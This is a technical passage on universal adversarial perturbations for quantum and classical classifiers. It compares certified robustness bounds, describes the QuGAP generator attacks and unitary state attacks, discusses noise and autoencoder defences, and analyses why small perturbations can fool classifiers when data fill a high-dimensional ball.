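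When the classifier is less confident about a direction, the sharpest threshold comes from a bound used to certify quantum classifiers, which Guan and Ying (2026) review in *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*. The bound needs only the measured class probabilities. It uses the fidelity distance, which is 1 − (x·y)² for two real unit vectors x and y. If the top two classes have probabilities P_A and P_B, the prediction can't change within a fidelity distance of ½(√P_A − √P_B)² from the input.

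Their bound protects an input from an attacker, but it applies equally to the attacker's own direction p̂. Every perturbed input is within an angle of arcsin(1/r) of p̂, which is a fidelity distance of at most 1/r². All inputs therefore go to class c if

r > √2 / (√P_c − √P_k),

where P_c and P_k are the top two probabilities at p̂. For two classes this is the best threshold that those probabilities alone can give. Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*, construct, for any state beyond the equivalent limit, a classifier with the same probabilities at the original state that classifies the other state differently.

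The table compares the perturbation lengths that each argument shows to be sufficient for two classes.

| Score gap m at p̂ | Theorem 1, d = 256 | Same proof, largest eigenvalue 1 | Expanded quadratic form | From the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 4.5 | 2.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 2,048 | 8.5 | 4.45 | 3.86 |
| 0.2 | 5,120 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 9.95 |

An attacker who knows O can often succeed with a smaller perturbation than the last column lists, because the boundary may be further from p̂ than the probabilities guarantee.

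### A classifier with one data qubit

*Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* includes an example small enough to check by hand. Each input is a point (x₁, x₂) on the unit circle, and its class depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign. The classifier has one qubit for the data and one for readout. After training on 850 of 1,000 random points, it classified nearly all of them correctly. The perturbation points along (1, −1)/√2, through the middle of one of the two quadrants where the signs differ.

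A perfect classifier for this task has a score gap of −2x₁x₂ in favour of "signs differ". The gap is 1 at p̂, and the nearest boundaries are the coordinate axes, 45° away on either side, so the exact threshold is √2. Theorem 1 gives 8.5 for this case (d = 2).

The most confident "same sign" input, (1, 1)/√2, is perpendicular to p and crosses over at r = 1, before some inputs that the classifier is less sure about. At r = √2, the inputs still in doubt are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which start on a decision boundary but point partly away from p. Adding (1, −1) to (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which is on a boundary again.

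### Typical inputs need less

The cross term 2r·xᵀOp̂ matters for these worst cases but is usually small in high dimensions. Op̂ is a fixed vector of length at most 1, so its product with a randomly directed input is typically no larger than about 1/√d, or 0.06 for d = 256. Suppose the classifier prefers another class to the target by a gap of g at input x, so that xᵀOx = −g. Ignoring the cross term, x moves to the target class when r²m exceeds g:

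r > √(g/m).

If the classifier assigns p̂ to the target class as confidently as it assigns x to its own class, the added vector must be as long as the input. An attacker who scales up an ordinary member of the target class should therefore expect to need r of about 1.

An attacker who knows the circuit can choose a better direction. For two classes, the highest possible m is the largest eigenvalue of O, and the matching eigenvector doesn't have to resemble any real input. If the data have gaps of 0.09 and that eigenvalue is 1, the formula gives r = 0.3.

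Inputs spread evenly over the sphere show how the target rate rises with r. Let half the eigenvalues of O be 1 and half −1, with d = 256. The gap of a random input is then roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2/(d + 2)), or 0.088, and each class has half the inputs. Adding a vector along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 gives

target rate ≈ Φ( r² / √(2/(d + 2) + 4r²/d) ).

At r = 0.1, only 54% of inputs are in the target class, whereas the earlier linear classifier would have 95% there in the same number of dimensions. The quantum classifier reaches 83% at r = 0.3 and 94% at r = 0.4. With the linear classifier, a short vector shifts the score of every input by r in the same direction. With the quantum classifier, only the r² term favours the target for every input, while the term proportional to r moves some inputs towards the target and others away from it. The length needed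 for a given target rate therefore falls roughly as the fourth root of d rather than its square root.

### What a short vector can't do

The trace distance between two quantum states is the largest difference in the probability of an outcome that any measurement can produce. For two real unit vectors at an angle ω, it equals sin ω. Adding a vector of length r < 1 to a normalised input rotates it by at most arcsin r, so the trace distance between the original and perturbed states is at most r.

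Weber and colleagues prove that a prediction can't change while the trace distance is below half the score gap. The leading class loses at most the trace distance in probability and a rival gains at most the same amount, so the gap shrinks by at most twice that distance. An input with a score gap above 2r therefore keeps its class. At r = 0.05, this protects every input with a gap above 0.1, even if the attacker tailors the vector to that input.

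The target rate therefore can't exceed the share of inputs already in the target class plus the share with gaps of 2r or less.

Guan and Ying's bound protects somewhat more. An input is safe whenever

r < (√P_A − √P_B) / √2.

For a fully confident prediction this gives 0.71, while half the gap gives 0.5. In a problem with many classes, where the top two might have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, it gives 0.16 instead of 0.1.

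The bound also takes little computation on real hardware, because it requires only repeated runs on the unperturbed input. Estimating the gradient for an attack takes 2·N_s·N_x runs, where N_s is the number of repetitions per measurement and N_x is the number of input coordinates. For 256 pixels and 1,000 repetitions, that is 512,000 runs for a single adversarial example. Guan and Ying report an experiment on a 20-qubit superconducting processor that used a less computationally demanding attack, which changes only the coordinates with the largest gradients. The certified lower bound stayed close to the size of the perturbations found by that attack, despite hardware noise.

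### How large the gaps are

Whether a short universal vector can work thus depends on the score gaps of real inputs, and amplitude encoding tends to keep these gaps small. Each class has an average encoded state, which is the density matrix obtained by averaging xxᵀ over the class's inputs. *Limitations of Amplitude Encoding on Quantum Classification* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, these averages become similar across classes as the dataset grows. The training loss then stays near ln K for K classes, which is what random guessing would give.

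For two equally common classes, the mean gap in favour of the correct class is half of tr[O(ρ_A − ρ_B)], where ρ_A and ρ_B are the two class averages. Since the eigenvalues of O are between −1 and 1, this gap can't exceed the trace distance between ρ_A and ρ_B. If that distance is 0.2, training can't raise the mean gap above 0.2. This limit doesn't apply to the largest eigenvalue of O, so a direction with m close to 1 may still exist. For an input with a gap of 0.2, such a direction gives r of about 0.45 before the cross term.

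Hur (2026), in *When Quantum Meets AI*, found the same link in experiments with other encodings. Hur trained eight-qubit classifiers on three sets of small greyscale images, using a fixed encoding, a trainable one, and one whose angles came from a neural network. Encodings with a larger trace distance between the class averages allowed larger gaps and gave higher test accuracy.

Large score gaps, or margins, are also associated with good performance on new data. *Margin-Based Generalization for Quantum Machine Learning with Classical Data Encoding* (2026) compared several predictors of the difference between training and test performance across 19,440 trained quantum networks, and the inverse of the margin was the best predictor.

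Hardware noise shrinks the score gaps but doesn't necessarily make the classifier easier to attack. Depolarising noise replaces the state with a completely random one with probability q. If all classes have the same number of measurement outcomes, this multiplies every score gap by 1 − q. The signs of the gaps don't change, so with enough repetitions the noisy circuit makes the same predictions as the noiseless one, and a given vector p changes the predictions for exactly the same inputs. The guarantees still get weaker, because they depend on the measured gap and assume that O could have eigenvalues as large as 1. With q = 0.5, an input whose gap was 0.2 has a measured gap of 0.1, and its guaranteed safe length drops from about 0.1 to 0.05.

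More generally, any noise that acts the same way on every input only changes the matrices M_c. Their eigenvalues remain between 0 and 1, so the quadratic form and all the thresholds above still hold.

### Acting on the state instead of the data

An attacker with access to the quantum computer could change the encoded state directly. Gong and Deng (2021) studied this case in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, before the theory of added vectors appeared. Their universal perturbation is one extra unitary operation that the attacker applies to every state before the classifier runs.

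A unitary operation preserves the angles between states, so it can't gather them around one direction as a long added vector does. Gong and Deng prove that it doesn't raise the error rate averaged over all possible states. Likewise, if the inputs cover all states evenly, the share in each class doesn't change. Such an attack works only because real data occupy a small part of the space, which the operation can rotate into another class's region. In one of their examples, a single operation made a quantum classifier misread images of a 1 and a 9. The fidelity between the original and altered images was about 78%, which corresponds to a rotation of 28°. An added vector would have to be at least 0.47 times as long as the inputs to rotate a state that far.

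### Where the argument stops

These thresholds all assume that the data is encoded once, as amplitudes. The same method gives different thresholds when several copies of x are loaded side by side, which Schuld calls repeated amplitude encoding. With k copies, the fidelity between two inputs is (x·y)²ᵏ. For a direction with m = 1, the sufficient length becomes 1/√(1 − 2^(−1/k)), which is 1.41 for one copy, 1.85 for two and 3.86 for ten. An input now keeps its class if its gap is above 2r√k, so the guarantee against short vectors is also weaker.

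Adding a constant extra coordinate can turn the quantum classifier into the linear one. Schuld mentions such dummy features as a way to add lower-order terms to the quadratic function. Suppose the circuit encodes (x, 1)/√2, and O swaps a direction w with the extra coordinate and gives zero for everything perpendicular to both. The score gap is then w·x. As before, a vector along w decides every prediction once r exceeds 1. Yet the direction (w, 0) has a score gap of zero, so Theorem 1 offers no guarantee at any length.

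Rotation encoding has no rescaling step. It uses each coordinate x_i as the angle of a gate, which sets one qubit to the amplitudes cos x_i and sin x_i. Adding π to a coordinate only flips the sign of both amplitudes, which no measurement can detect. Adding the vector (π, π, …, π), or any whole multiple of it, therefore changes no prediction. These multiples can be arbitrarily long, so no perturbation length guarantees success in every direction.

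Circuits that load the data repeatedly, with trainable gates in between, are even harder to analyse. Pérez-Salinas, Cervera-Lierta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Data re-uploading for a universal quantum classifier* that such a circuit can serve as a universal classifier even with a single qubit. Jerbi, Fiderer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantum Machine Learning Beyond Kernel Methods* that an input no longer has one fixed encoded state, because the state also depends on the trained gates. Adding p to the data changes every loading step, so (x + p)ᵀO(x + p) no longer describes the result.

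Jerbi and colleagues also prove that a larger circuit with a fixed encoding can reproduce any such classifier, though in general the number of extra qubits must grow at least in proportion to the number of loading gates. The larger circuit's score gap is again linear in the density matrix of a fixed encoded state, but this doesn't make the thresholds valid again. In one of their constructions, the extra qubits hold the binary digits of each coordinate. Two inputs that differ in a single digit then have perpendicular states, so even a tiny added vector can move the state by the maximum trace distance of 1.

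Some circuits load only an approximation of the input, because this takes fewer gates. *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) reports tests of quantum classifiers on two image datasets. The adversarial examples were not universal and were computed against a classical network, not the quantum circuit. The quantum classifiers resisted them well, and those with approximate inputs did slightly better than those with exact ones. The approximation error has a limited effect on the thresholds. If the loaded state is within a trace distance τ of the exact one, each score gap changes by at most 2τ, so a vector that gives the target class a lead of more than 2τ on every exactly loaded input also works on the approximate ones.

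## Quantum classifiers: attacks learned by a generator

A universal perturbation fitted to the classifier and its inputs can be much shorter than one made by scaling up a member of the target class, because scaling takes no account of where the data lie. *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* presents two methods for finding good perturbations. QuGAP-A learns a vector to add to the data, and QuGAP-U learns a fixed quantum operation to apply to the encoded state.

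### Learning a vector

QuGAP-A adapts a technique used against image networks. It trains a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into a perturbation. The attacker draws 256 random numbers once and keeps them fixed. The generator passes them through hidden layers of 512, 1,024 and 512 units and outputs one value per pixel. The attacker scales this output to keep its norm below a chosen limit and adds it to every training image. The attacker then encodes the resulting images as quantum states and runs them through the trained classifier.

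The generator learns by minimising a loss. For an attack on target class t, the loss is the cross-entropy

−Σ ln P_t(x + p),

summed over the training images, which falls as the target class becomes more probable. An attack without a target minimises +Σ ln P_c(x + p) instead, where c is the true class of each image. Only the generator's weights change during training.

Because the random numbers stay fixed, the trained generator produces a single vector. Its roughly 1.3 million weights only determine 256 pixel values, which an attacker could also adjust directly with the same gradients. After training, the attacker no longer needs access to the classifier.

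The researchers tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), both reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. The two-class tasks were 0 against 1 and T-shirts against trousers. The four-class tasks added 2 and 3 to the digits, and pullovers and dresses to the clothes. Eight qubits held the image, and one or two more gave the prediction. Each layer of the classifier rotated every qubit by adjustable angles and then entangled the qubits. The classifiers had 10 to 60 layers, with 270 to 1,800 adjustable angles in total. Their accuracy was about 100% on two digits, 94% on four digits, 94% on two types of clothes and 88% on four. The researchers ran all the experiments in simulation, without noise.

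The attacks limited the maximum norm of the perturbation, and the researchers repeated each setting ten times. They measured the share of correctly classified images that the classifier misclassified after the attack. This share rose with the limit and levelled off at around 50% for two classes and 75% for four, as expected if the classifier assigns every image to one class. Attacks aimed at the digit 2 and at trousers worked about as well as untargeted ones. As a baseline, they trained perturbations against an ordinary convolutional network and added them to the quantum classifiers' inputs. These perturbations had little effect, especially on the images of clothes.

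The fooling rate for a quantum classifier can exceed the 50% ceiling because the classifier always puts x and −x in the same class, which lets a single vector swap two classes. Suppose the classes have perpendicular prototypes e₁ and e₂, and the classifier picks the class with the larger value of (e_k·x)². Adding −a(e₁ + e₂) turns e₁ into (1 − a)e₁ − a·e₂, which belongs to class 2 if a is above ½. The same vector sends e₂ to class 1. The fooling rate is then 100% at r just above 0.71, while the target rate for either class is 50%. The experiments ruled out this particular attack by setting negative pixels to zero. If the two prototypes are images that share no bright pixels, this reduces the perturbed e₁ to (1 − a)e₁, which stays in class 1.

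### How long the learned vectors are

With 256 pixels, a maximum-norm limit of ε allows a Euclidean length of up to 16ε. The paper's example perturbation has ε = 0.30, so its length is at most 4.8. Its relative size, r, depends on how the images were scaled when the attacker added it, which is unclear from the paper. If the images had length 1, r could be as high as 4.8. If their pixels ran from 0 to 1, a typical digit would have a length of roughly 5, and r would be at most about 1.

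Theorem 1 requires a length of at least 1,024 for these images, more than 200 times the higher of the two figures. The bound based on the top two class probabilities is much closer to the experimental results. For two classes and unit-length images, it guarantees that a vector of length 4.8 sends every input to the target class if the score gap in the vector's own direction is above 0.41. Typical inputs need an r of only about 1 if the classifier is as confident about that direction as it is about the inputs.

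Clipping makes the comparison less exact. The software rescales the perturbed image, sets negative pixels to zero and rescales again. A negative entry of p therefore darkens a white pixel but has no effect on a black one. If half the entries are 0.30 and half are −0.30, p has length 4.8, but an all-black image would change by only 3.4. The change that reaches the classifier thus varies from image to image, even though the attacker always adds the same vector.

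At these sizes, the perturbed picture may no longer show the original object. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates "relevant" perturbations, which change an input's true class, from "irrelevant" ones, which don't. A classifier should change its answer after a relevant perturbation, so a high fooling rate is weaker evidence of a flaw when the added pattern is as strong as the picture than the same rate is at r = 4%.

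### Rotating the encoded state

QuGAP-U replaces the neural network with a quantum circuit placed in front of the classifier. The circuit takes in the encoded state and applies the same unitary operation U to every input. Since U preserves length, the attacker needs another measure of how much it changes the state. The paper uses fidelity, which for two states ψ and φ is

F = |⟨ψ|φ⟩|².

For real unit vectors at an angle ω, the fidelity F is cos²ω. It equals 1 for identical states and 0 for perpendicular ones, and a fidelity of 0.90 corresponds to a rotation of about 18°. The generator minimises the fooling loss plus α(1 − F)², so a larger α keeps the altered states closer to the originals. A quantum computer can measure F with a circuit called the swap test.

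The researchers compared QuGAP-U with qBIM, the method Gong and Deng used, which trains a single layer of gates and keeps their angles close to zero. They used two datasets, MNIST digits at 8 by 8 pixels and quantum states from the transverse-field Ising model, a chain of tiny magnets in a sideways magnetic field. For the Ising states, the classifier had to tell which of two magnetic phases each state belonged to. The attacked classifiers had ten layers. QuGAP-U's generator had 30 layers for the Ising states and 200 for the digits.

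The table gives the share of correctly classified inputs that each attack changed to a wrong class. The second column, √(1 − F), is the length of the shortest added vector that could rotate an input as far as the attack does.

| Minimum average fidelity | Equivalent r | Ising, qBIM | Ising, QuGAP-U | MNIST, qBIM | MNIST, QuGAP-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |
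| 0.90 | 0.32 | 6.4% | 54.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0.39 | 9.4% | 54.9% | 0% | 12.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 13.4% | 54.9% | 0% | 36.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 16.7% | 54.9% | 0.05% | 50.8% |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 23.3% | 54.9% | 0.15% | 55.0% |

Much of QuGAP-U's advantage probably comes from its deeper circuit. An arbitrary unitary operation in d dimensions has about d² free parameters, and the researchers chose the generator's depth to roughly match that number. Adding layers to qBIM didn't help, because every gate then needed tighter limits to keep the same fidelity.

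The researchers also optimised U directly as a matrix, without building it from gates. The misclassification rate approached 100% on the digits, at much lower fidelity, but stayed at about 54% on the Ising states. In principle, a unitary operation can reverse every prediction of a two-class classifier if the eigenvalues of the score-gap matrix O come in pairs λ and −λ, because some U then turns O into −O. A classifier with an extra readout qubit need not have such pairs, so the highest possible rate depends on the classifier as well as the data.

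### Theorems about random states

Gong and Deng's first theorem concerns a different kind of universality, in which one altered input fools several classifiers. Suppose there are k classifiers, each of which misclassifies at least a share μ of all inputs. For at least a share R₀ of the inputs, some perturbation of size ε then fools all k classifiers if

ε² ≥ (4/d) · ln[ 2k / (μ(1 − R₀)) ].

For n qubits, d is 2ⁿ, so going from one classifier to k raises the required ε² by (4/2ⁿ)·ln k. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase of order ln k/2ⁿ in the perturbation strength, but the formula bounds the square of ε. At μ = 5% and R₀ = 50%, the required ε with eight qubits is 0.26 for one classifier and 0.32 for eight. With 20 qubits and eight classifiers, it is 0.005. Here ε is a distance between the unitary operations that prepare the states, so these figures can't be read as values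 of r.

The proof assumes that inputs are spread evenly over all such operations. Like the isoperimetric theorems for the sphere, it lets the perturbation differ for each input, so it doesn't show that a short universal perturbation exists.

The second theorem is about one classifier and one fixed unitary operation. It has two parts. The error rate on M random test states is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2M)) of the true error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 test states and δ = 5%, that is 14 percentage points. The true error rate, averaged over all possible classification rules and training sets, is in turn at least

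1 − d′(N² + d + 1) / (d(d + 1)),

where N is the number of training examples and d′ the number of classes. This lower bound approaches 1 as qubits are added.

Neither part measures the harm done by an attack, since a fixed unitary operation leaves the average error over all states unchanged.

The limit of 1 is also too high. If the training data contain no information about a new state, a two-class classifier can still guess, so its expected error should approach 1/2. The proof starts from a quantum version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method does well when averaged over all possible rules. That version concerns how well a classifier reproduces a whole output state. To apply it to classes, the proof assumes that a correct prediction requires a fidelity of at least 1/d′ between the predicted and true output states. But in a large space, two states can have the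 same most likely class and almost no overlap.

Gong and Deng's own simulations are consistent with the lower figure. As they strengthened the universal attack on the Ising classifiers, accuracy fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. The loss kept rising because it also depends on how much probability the classifiers assign to wrong answers.

Real data are spread very unevenly. Images have no negative pixels, so at 16 by 16 pixels they are confined to about one part in 10⁷⁷ of the unit sphere. Gong and Deng's eight classifiers were 92% to 96% accurate on Ising states, whereas the random-state argument implies they would do no better than chance. Liu interprets the no-free-lunch theorem as describing a change in the data's distribution, where high accuracy on one distribution is little evidence of accuracy on another. Gong and Deng acknowledge that genuine inputs may fill only a tiny part of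 the space and say this could make defences possible.

Gong and Deng's experiments are better evidence than the theorems that such attacks work on real data. They altered images of a 1 and a 9 so that each fooled all eight classifiers, at a fidelity of about 96%, or a rotation of 12°. A single operation that worked on both digits needed a rotation of 28°, even though it fooled only one classifier. On the Ising states, they tested groups of three classifiers, and at ε = 0.18 tailored perturbations made 37% of test states fool all three. The share was lower when the attacker knew only one of the three. Even without any perturbation, five of 100 test states fooled all eight classifiers.

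### Access to the data or to the state

One could object that QuGAP-A isn't really an attack on a quantum system, because a quantum gate can't add p and rescale the result. Gates preserve the angles between states, but with r = √2, two perpendicular inputs that are also perpendicular to p end up 48° apart. The attacker must therefore change the ordinary data before encoding, and can't use this method on data that are quantum from the start, such as the Ising states.

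The 2024 paper argues in response that this is the access a real attacker is most likely to have when the data are classical, since the encoded state goes straight into the classifier. The survey by Razavi-Far and colleagues supports this. It groups attacks by target (input, circuit, measurement or hardware) and finds that input attacks are the most common.

A unitary attack on encoded images requires much more access, and an attacker who has it may not need a subtle perturbation. For example, with two classes, flipping the readout qubit just before measurement reverses every prediction. *Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* (2025) considers attackers who insert trained gates between a classifier's layers, and limits these attacks by penalising the gates' total distance from the identity.

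Dowling, West and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness guarantees for quantum classifiers*, study attackers who can change only the classical data. They find evidence that some classifiers resist universal attacks if the circuit is chaotic enough, meaning that it spreads local information through all the qubits in a complicated way. This result rests on a conjecture supported by simulations. It applies to encodings that use the data as rotation angles, but not to amplitude encoding.

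### Noise and defences

Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) proposed using quantum noise as a defence, with a guarantee against any unknown perturbation. *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* (2025) tested a guarantee of this kind on hardware. Under depolarising noise of strength q, a prediction is safe while the trace distance between the original and altered states is below

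q/(2(1 − q)) · (√(p_A/(1 − p_A)) − 1),

where p_A is the probability of the predicted class. The measured robustness followed a similar trend but departed from the formula, because the processor also had bit-flip and phase-flip errors.

The formula doesn't show that noise makes a classifier safer. When two classes have equal numbers of measurement outcomes, the guaranteed safe distance is never larger with noise than without it, whatever the values of q and the score gap. For example, if the noiseless classifier is certain about an input, q = 0.5 gives p_A = 0.75, where p_A is the probability measured with the noise present, and the guaranteed distance is 0.37. Without noise, the guaranteed distance is half the score gap, which is 0.5 for this input.

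Noise increases the number of runs a classifier needs. Razavi-Far and colleagues put typical qubit error rates between 0.01% and 1%, and *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of attacks on quantum models, simulated noise at 1%. The 20-layer, two-class classifier in the 2024 experiments has 180 qubit rotations. If each rotation has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that none fails is 16%, and counting the entangling gates would lower it further. If every failure randomised the output, the score gaps would shrink to 16% of their original size, and measuring them with the same relative precision would take about 37 times as many runs. Both the attacker estimating gradients and the user making predictions would need these extra runs.

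The QuGAP attacks have only been simulated, and the paper leaves noise and real hardware to future work. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) argues that a faithful test needs adversarial examples generated on the hardware itself.

Weak attacks can also make a classifier look robust. *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) attacked a two-qubit classifier trained on points arranged in two crescents. Attacks that followed the gradient succeeded, while uniform noise added to the encoding angles had a negligible effect at every strength tested. The paper suggests that the data and the quantum state may differ fundamentally in their vulnerability, but it compares optimised perturbations with random ones, which are usually much weaker. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion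 Detection* (2026) describes earlier work on another two-qubit classifier, in which gradient attacks also did far better than random changes to the same inputs.

Other defences try to clean the input with an autoencoder, which compresses and then reconstructs data. Once trained on genuine inputs, it should discard whatever doesn't resemble them. *Classical Autoencoder Distillation of Quantum Adversarial Manipulations* (2025) applies this defence to a 100-layer classifier with amplitude encoding. Without the defence, accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST fell as the attack strength rose from 0 to 0.3, whether or not the attacker knew the classifier. *Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders* (2026) uses a quantum autoencoder that needs no adversarial examples for training and also reports a fidelity for each input.

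A universal vector with a large norm could get past a quantum autoencoder. An ideal autoencoder preserves every state in some linear subspace, which should contain the genuine inputs and therefore any weighted sum of them. If the attacker scales up a genuine member of the target class and adds it to another image, the autoencoder will return the perturbed state unchanged, with a fidelity of 1.

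## Data spread through a ball: why small perturbations can suffice

If a classifier doesn't rescale its inputs, an attacker can change a prediction by altering an input's length as well as its direction. In high dimensions, most inputs are nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so adding a short vector makes them slightly longer. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) prove in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that adding such a vector can push almost all inputs out of a bounded class region.

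### A class that fills the unit ball

The simplest case has two classes. The first class occupies the ball of radius 1 around the origin, and every point outside the ball belongs to the second. The inputs of the first class are spread evenly through the ball, and an attacker adds the same vector p, of length ε, to all of them.

This shifts the whole ball, so the inputs that keep their class are those that land where the shifted ball overlaps the original one. The overlap is shaped like a lens. Its rim is where the two spheres meet, and by Pythagoras' theorem the rim has radius √(1 − ε²/4). A ball of that radius, centred midway between the two original centres, contains the whole lens. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so

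share of inputs that stay ≤ (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2) ≤ e^(−dε²/8).

The fooling rate for this class is therefore at least 1 − e^(−dε²/8). At ε = 2 the two balls only touch, so the perturbation moves every input out of the original ball.

The true fooling rate is higher. Cutting the lens in half gives two equal caps, so the share of inputs that leave the ball equals the share of the ball within ε/2 of the plane through its centre perpendicular to p. Each coordinate of a random point in the ball is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√(d + 2), so the fooling rate is about 2Φ(ε√(d + 2)/2) − 1.

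| ε | Guaranteed fooling rate (d = 784) | Approximate true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 99.98% | 99.997% |

Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 784 dimensions, fewer than 0.1% of the inputs have length below 0.99, so the relative size r is almost the same as ε. The perturbation length that guarantees a given fooling rate falls as 1/√d. For a 98% fooling rate, it is 0.56 in 100 dimensions and 0.014 in 150,528.

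The squared length of a perturbed input shows why the attack works:

‖x + p‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·p + ε².

The last term is positive and the same for every input, 0.04 at ε = 0.2. The middle term can have either sign but is typically about 0.014 in size, and ‖x‖² is on average about 0.0025 below 1. Most inputs therefore land outside the ball, with a length of about 1.02.

These inputs started very close to the decision boundary, at an average distance from the surface of 1/(d + 1), or 0.0013. An attacker who could tailor the perturbation to each input would push it straight outwards, and a length of 0.0009 would move half of them across the boundary. A universal vector has to be 0.048 long to do the same, which is 54 times as long.

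Because the ball is the same in every direction, the attacker can choose a direction at random without knowing anything about the classifier. Dohmatob and colleagues tested this with 10,000 random points in the ball and a random direction. Their definition of the fooling rate lets the attacker pick the sign and length of the step separately for each input, which a universal vector doesn't allow. But the proof uses only the single shift p, so the bound also holds for universal vectors.

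### Regions of any shape

Dohmatob and colleagues extend the result to any compact (closed and bounded) region, if the data are spread evenly through it. Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the region. Their Theorem 7 states that some vector of length at most ε has a fooling rate of at least 1 − e^(−dε²/(32R²)). For R = 1 and d = 784, this guarantees a fooling rate of at least 62% at ε = 0.2 and 98% at ε = 0.4.

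The proof shifts the region by a random vector from the ball of radius ε and computes the average overlap between the shifted region and the original. By the Riesz–Sobolev rearrangement inequality, a ball has the largest average overlap of all regions with the same volume. Any other shape therefore loses at least as many of its inputs on average as a ball does, and at least one vector moves at least that average number out of the region.

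The theorem's lengths are twice those for the ball, but this factor is larger than necessary in high dimensions, where almost every vector in the ball of radius ε has length close to ε. At R = 1, d = 784 and ε = 0.2, the average share of inputs that stays is at most about 2%. So at least four in five random vectors must move 90% or more of the inputs; otherwise the average would be higher.

Most of a region's volume can't lie much closer to the origin than R, because there isn't enough room there. The perturbation's length is therefore at most about ε/R times the length of a typical input.

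For some shapes, far shorter vectors are enough. One example is the cube of all 784-pixel images with values from 0 to 1, which has an R of about 6.8. (The paper's formula for a cube gives twice this radius.) Theorem 7 guarantees a fooling rate of 98% at ε = 2.7. But adding 0.005 to every pixel, a vector of length 0.14, moves 98% of the images out of the cube, because that many have at least one pixel above 0.995. A vector of the same length that changes a single pixel moves only 14% out. The example also shows how artificial a bounded region can be, since every image outside the cube has invalid pixel values, and clipping would bring it back inside.

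The theorem gives no guarantee for regions of infinite volume, such as the two half-spaces of a linear classifier. The regions of any classifier together fill the whole space, so at least one must be unbounded. The theorem also guarantees only that inputs leave their region, not that they all arrive in the same one when there are three or more classes.

### Rescaling and uneven data

For a ball around the origin, rescaling every input to length 1 removes the effect of the attack, because the classifier distinguishes the two classes only by length, and x and x + p then have the same length. At ε = 0.2 the perturbation still changes the direction of a typical input by 11°, but this matters only if the decision boundary depends on direction, as it did for the linear classifier with inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

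If the ball's centre is away from the origin, the same shift is smaller relative to the inputs. With the centre at a distance of 3, a typical input has length 3.16, so ε = 0.2 corresponds to r = 6%. Rescaling no longer cancels the attack completely, because moving away from the ball's centre also changes an input's direction from the origin.

The assumption of evenly spread data matters more, because it places nearly every input next to the boundary. Suppose the class region is still the unit ball but all the inputs have length 0.9. A perturbation perpendicular to a typical input must be longer than √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44 to push it out of the ball. If the inputs have length 0.5, the perturbation must be longer than 0.87, which is more than the length of the inputs themselves.

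Data that vary in only a few directions also require longer vectors. If the inputs are spread evenly through a 20-dimensional slice of the ball, adding a vector perpendicular to the slice leaves a fraction (1 − ε²)^10 of them inside the ball. A fooling rate of 98% then requires ε = 0.57, regardless of how many pixels the images have.

Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that the data needn't be uniform if their density stays above some positive minimum. This can't be enough for fooling rates close to 100%. If half the data are spread evenly and the other half sit near the centre of the ball, the density is at least half the uniform value everywhere, but a short vector fools the classifier only on the first half. An upper limit on the density is enough. If the density is at most A times the uniform density everywhere, the share of the data on which the classifier isn't fooled is at most A·e^(−dε²/8).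 For A = 10, d = 784 and ε = 0.2, the fooling rate is still at least 80%.

*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023), the conference version of the paper, leaves the section on bounded regions out of its main text, but its conclusion still mentions the result.

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares a cube with a ball and suggests that evenly spread data are harder to attack in the cube, even in high dimensions, though it notes that photographs are far from uniform. The comparison uses absolute lengths, and inputs in the cube have a typical length of √(d/3), so a perturbation of fixed length still becomes small relative to them as d grows.

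Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove a result in the opposite direction in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. If a classifier resists every perturbation of length ε, including ones tailored to individual inputs, on all but a small share of the data, then at least one class must have nearly all its data in a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−dε). They suggest that common image datasets may be concentrated in this way, since people recognise images robustly and some defences are provably robust on those datasets.

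Concentration alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because the classes could be concentrated in the same place. One of their examples avoids this. Half the data lie around one point on the unit sphere, at angles spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 radians from it. The other half are spread over the rest of the sphere. A linear classifier can separate the two groups. Turning inputs by 0.01 radians changes its prediction for only about 10% of the first group in any number of dimensions, and for almost none of the second group in high dimensions.

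### Two overlapping balls and a flat boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, study a model in which the direction of the perturbation is decisive. Each of two classes has its data in a ball of radius 1, and the balls are centred at −h and h on the first axis. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of the first coordinate, so the decision boundary is a plane midway between the centres, at distance h from each. The density of each class is at most A times the uniform density, so A = 1 means evenly spread data.

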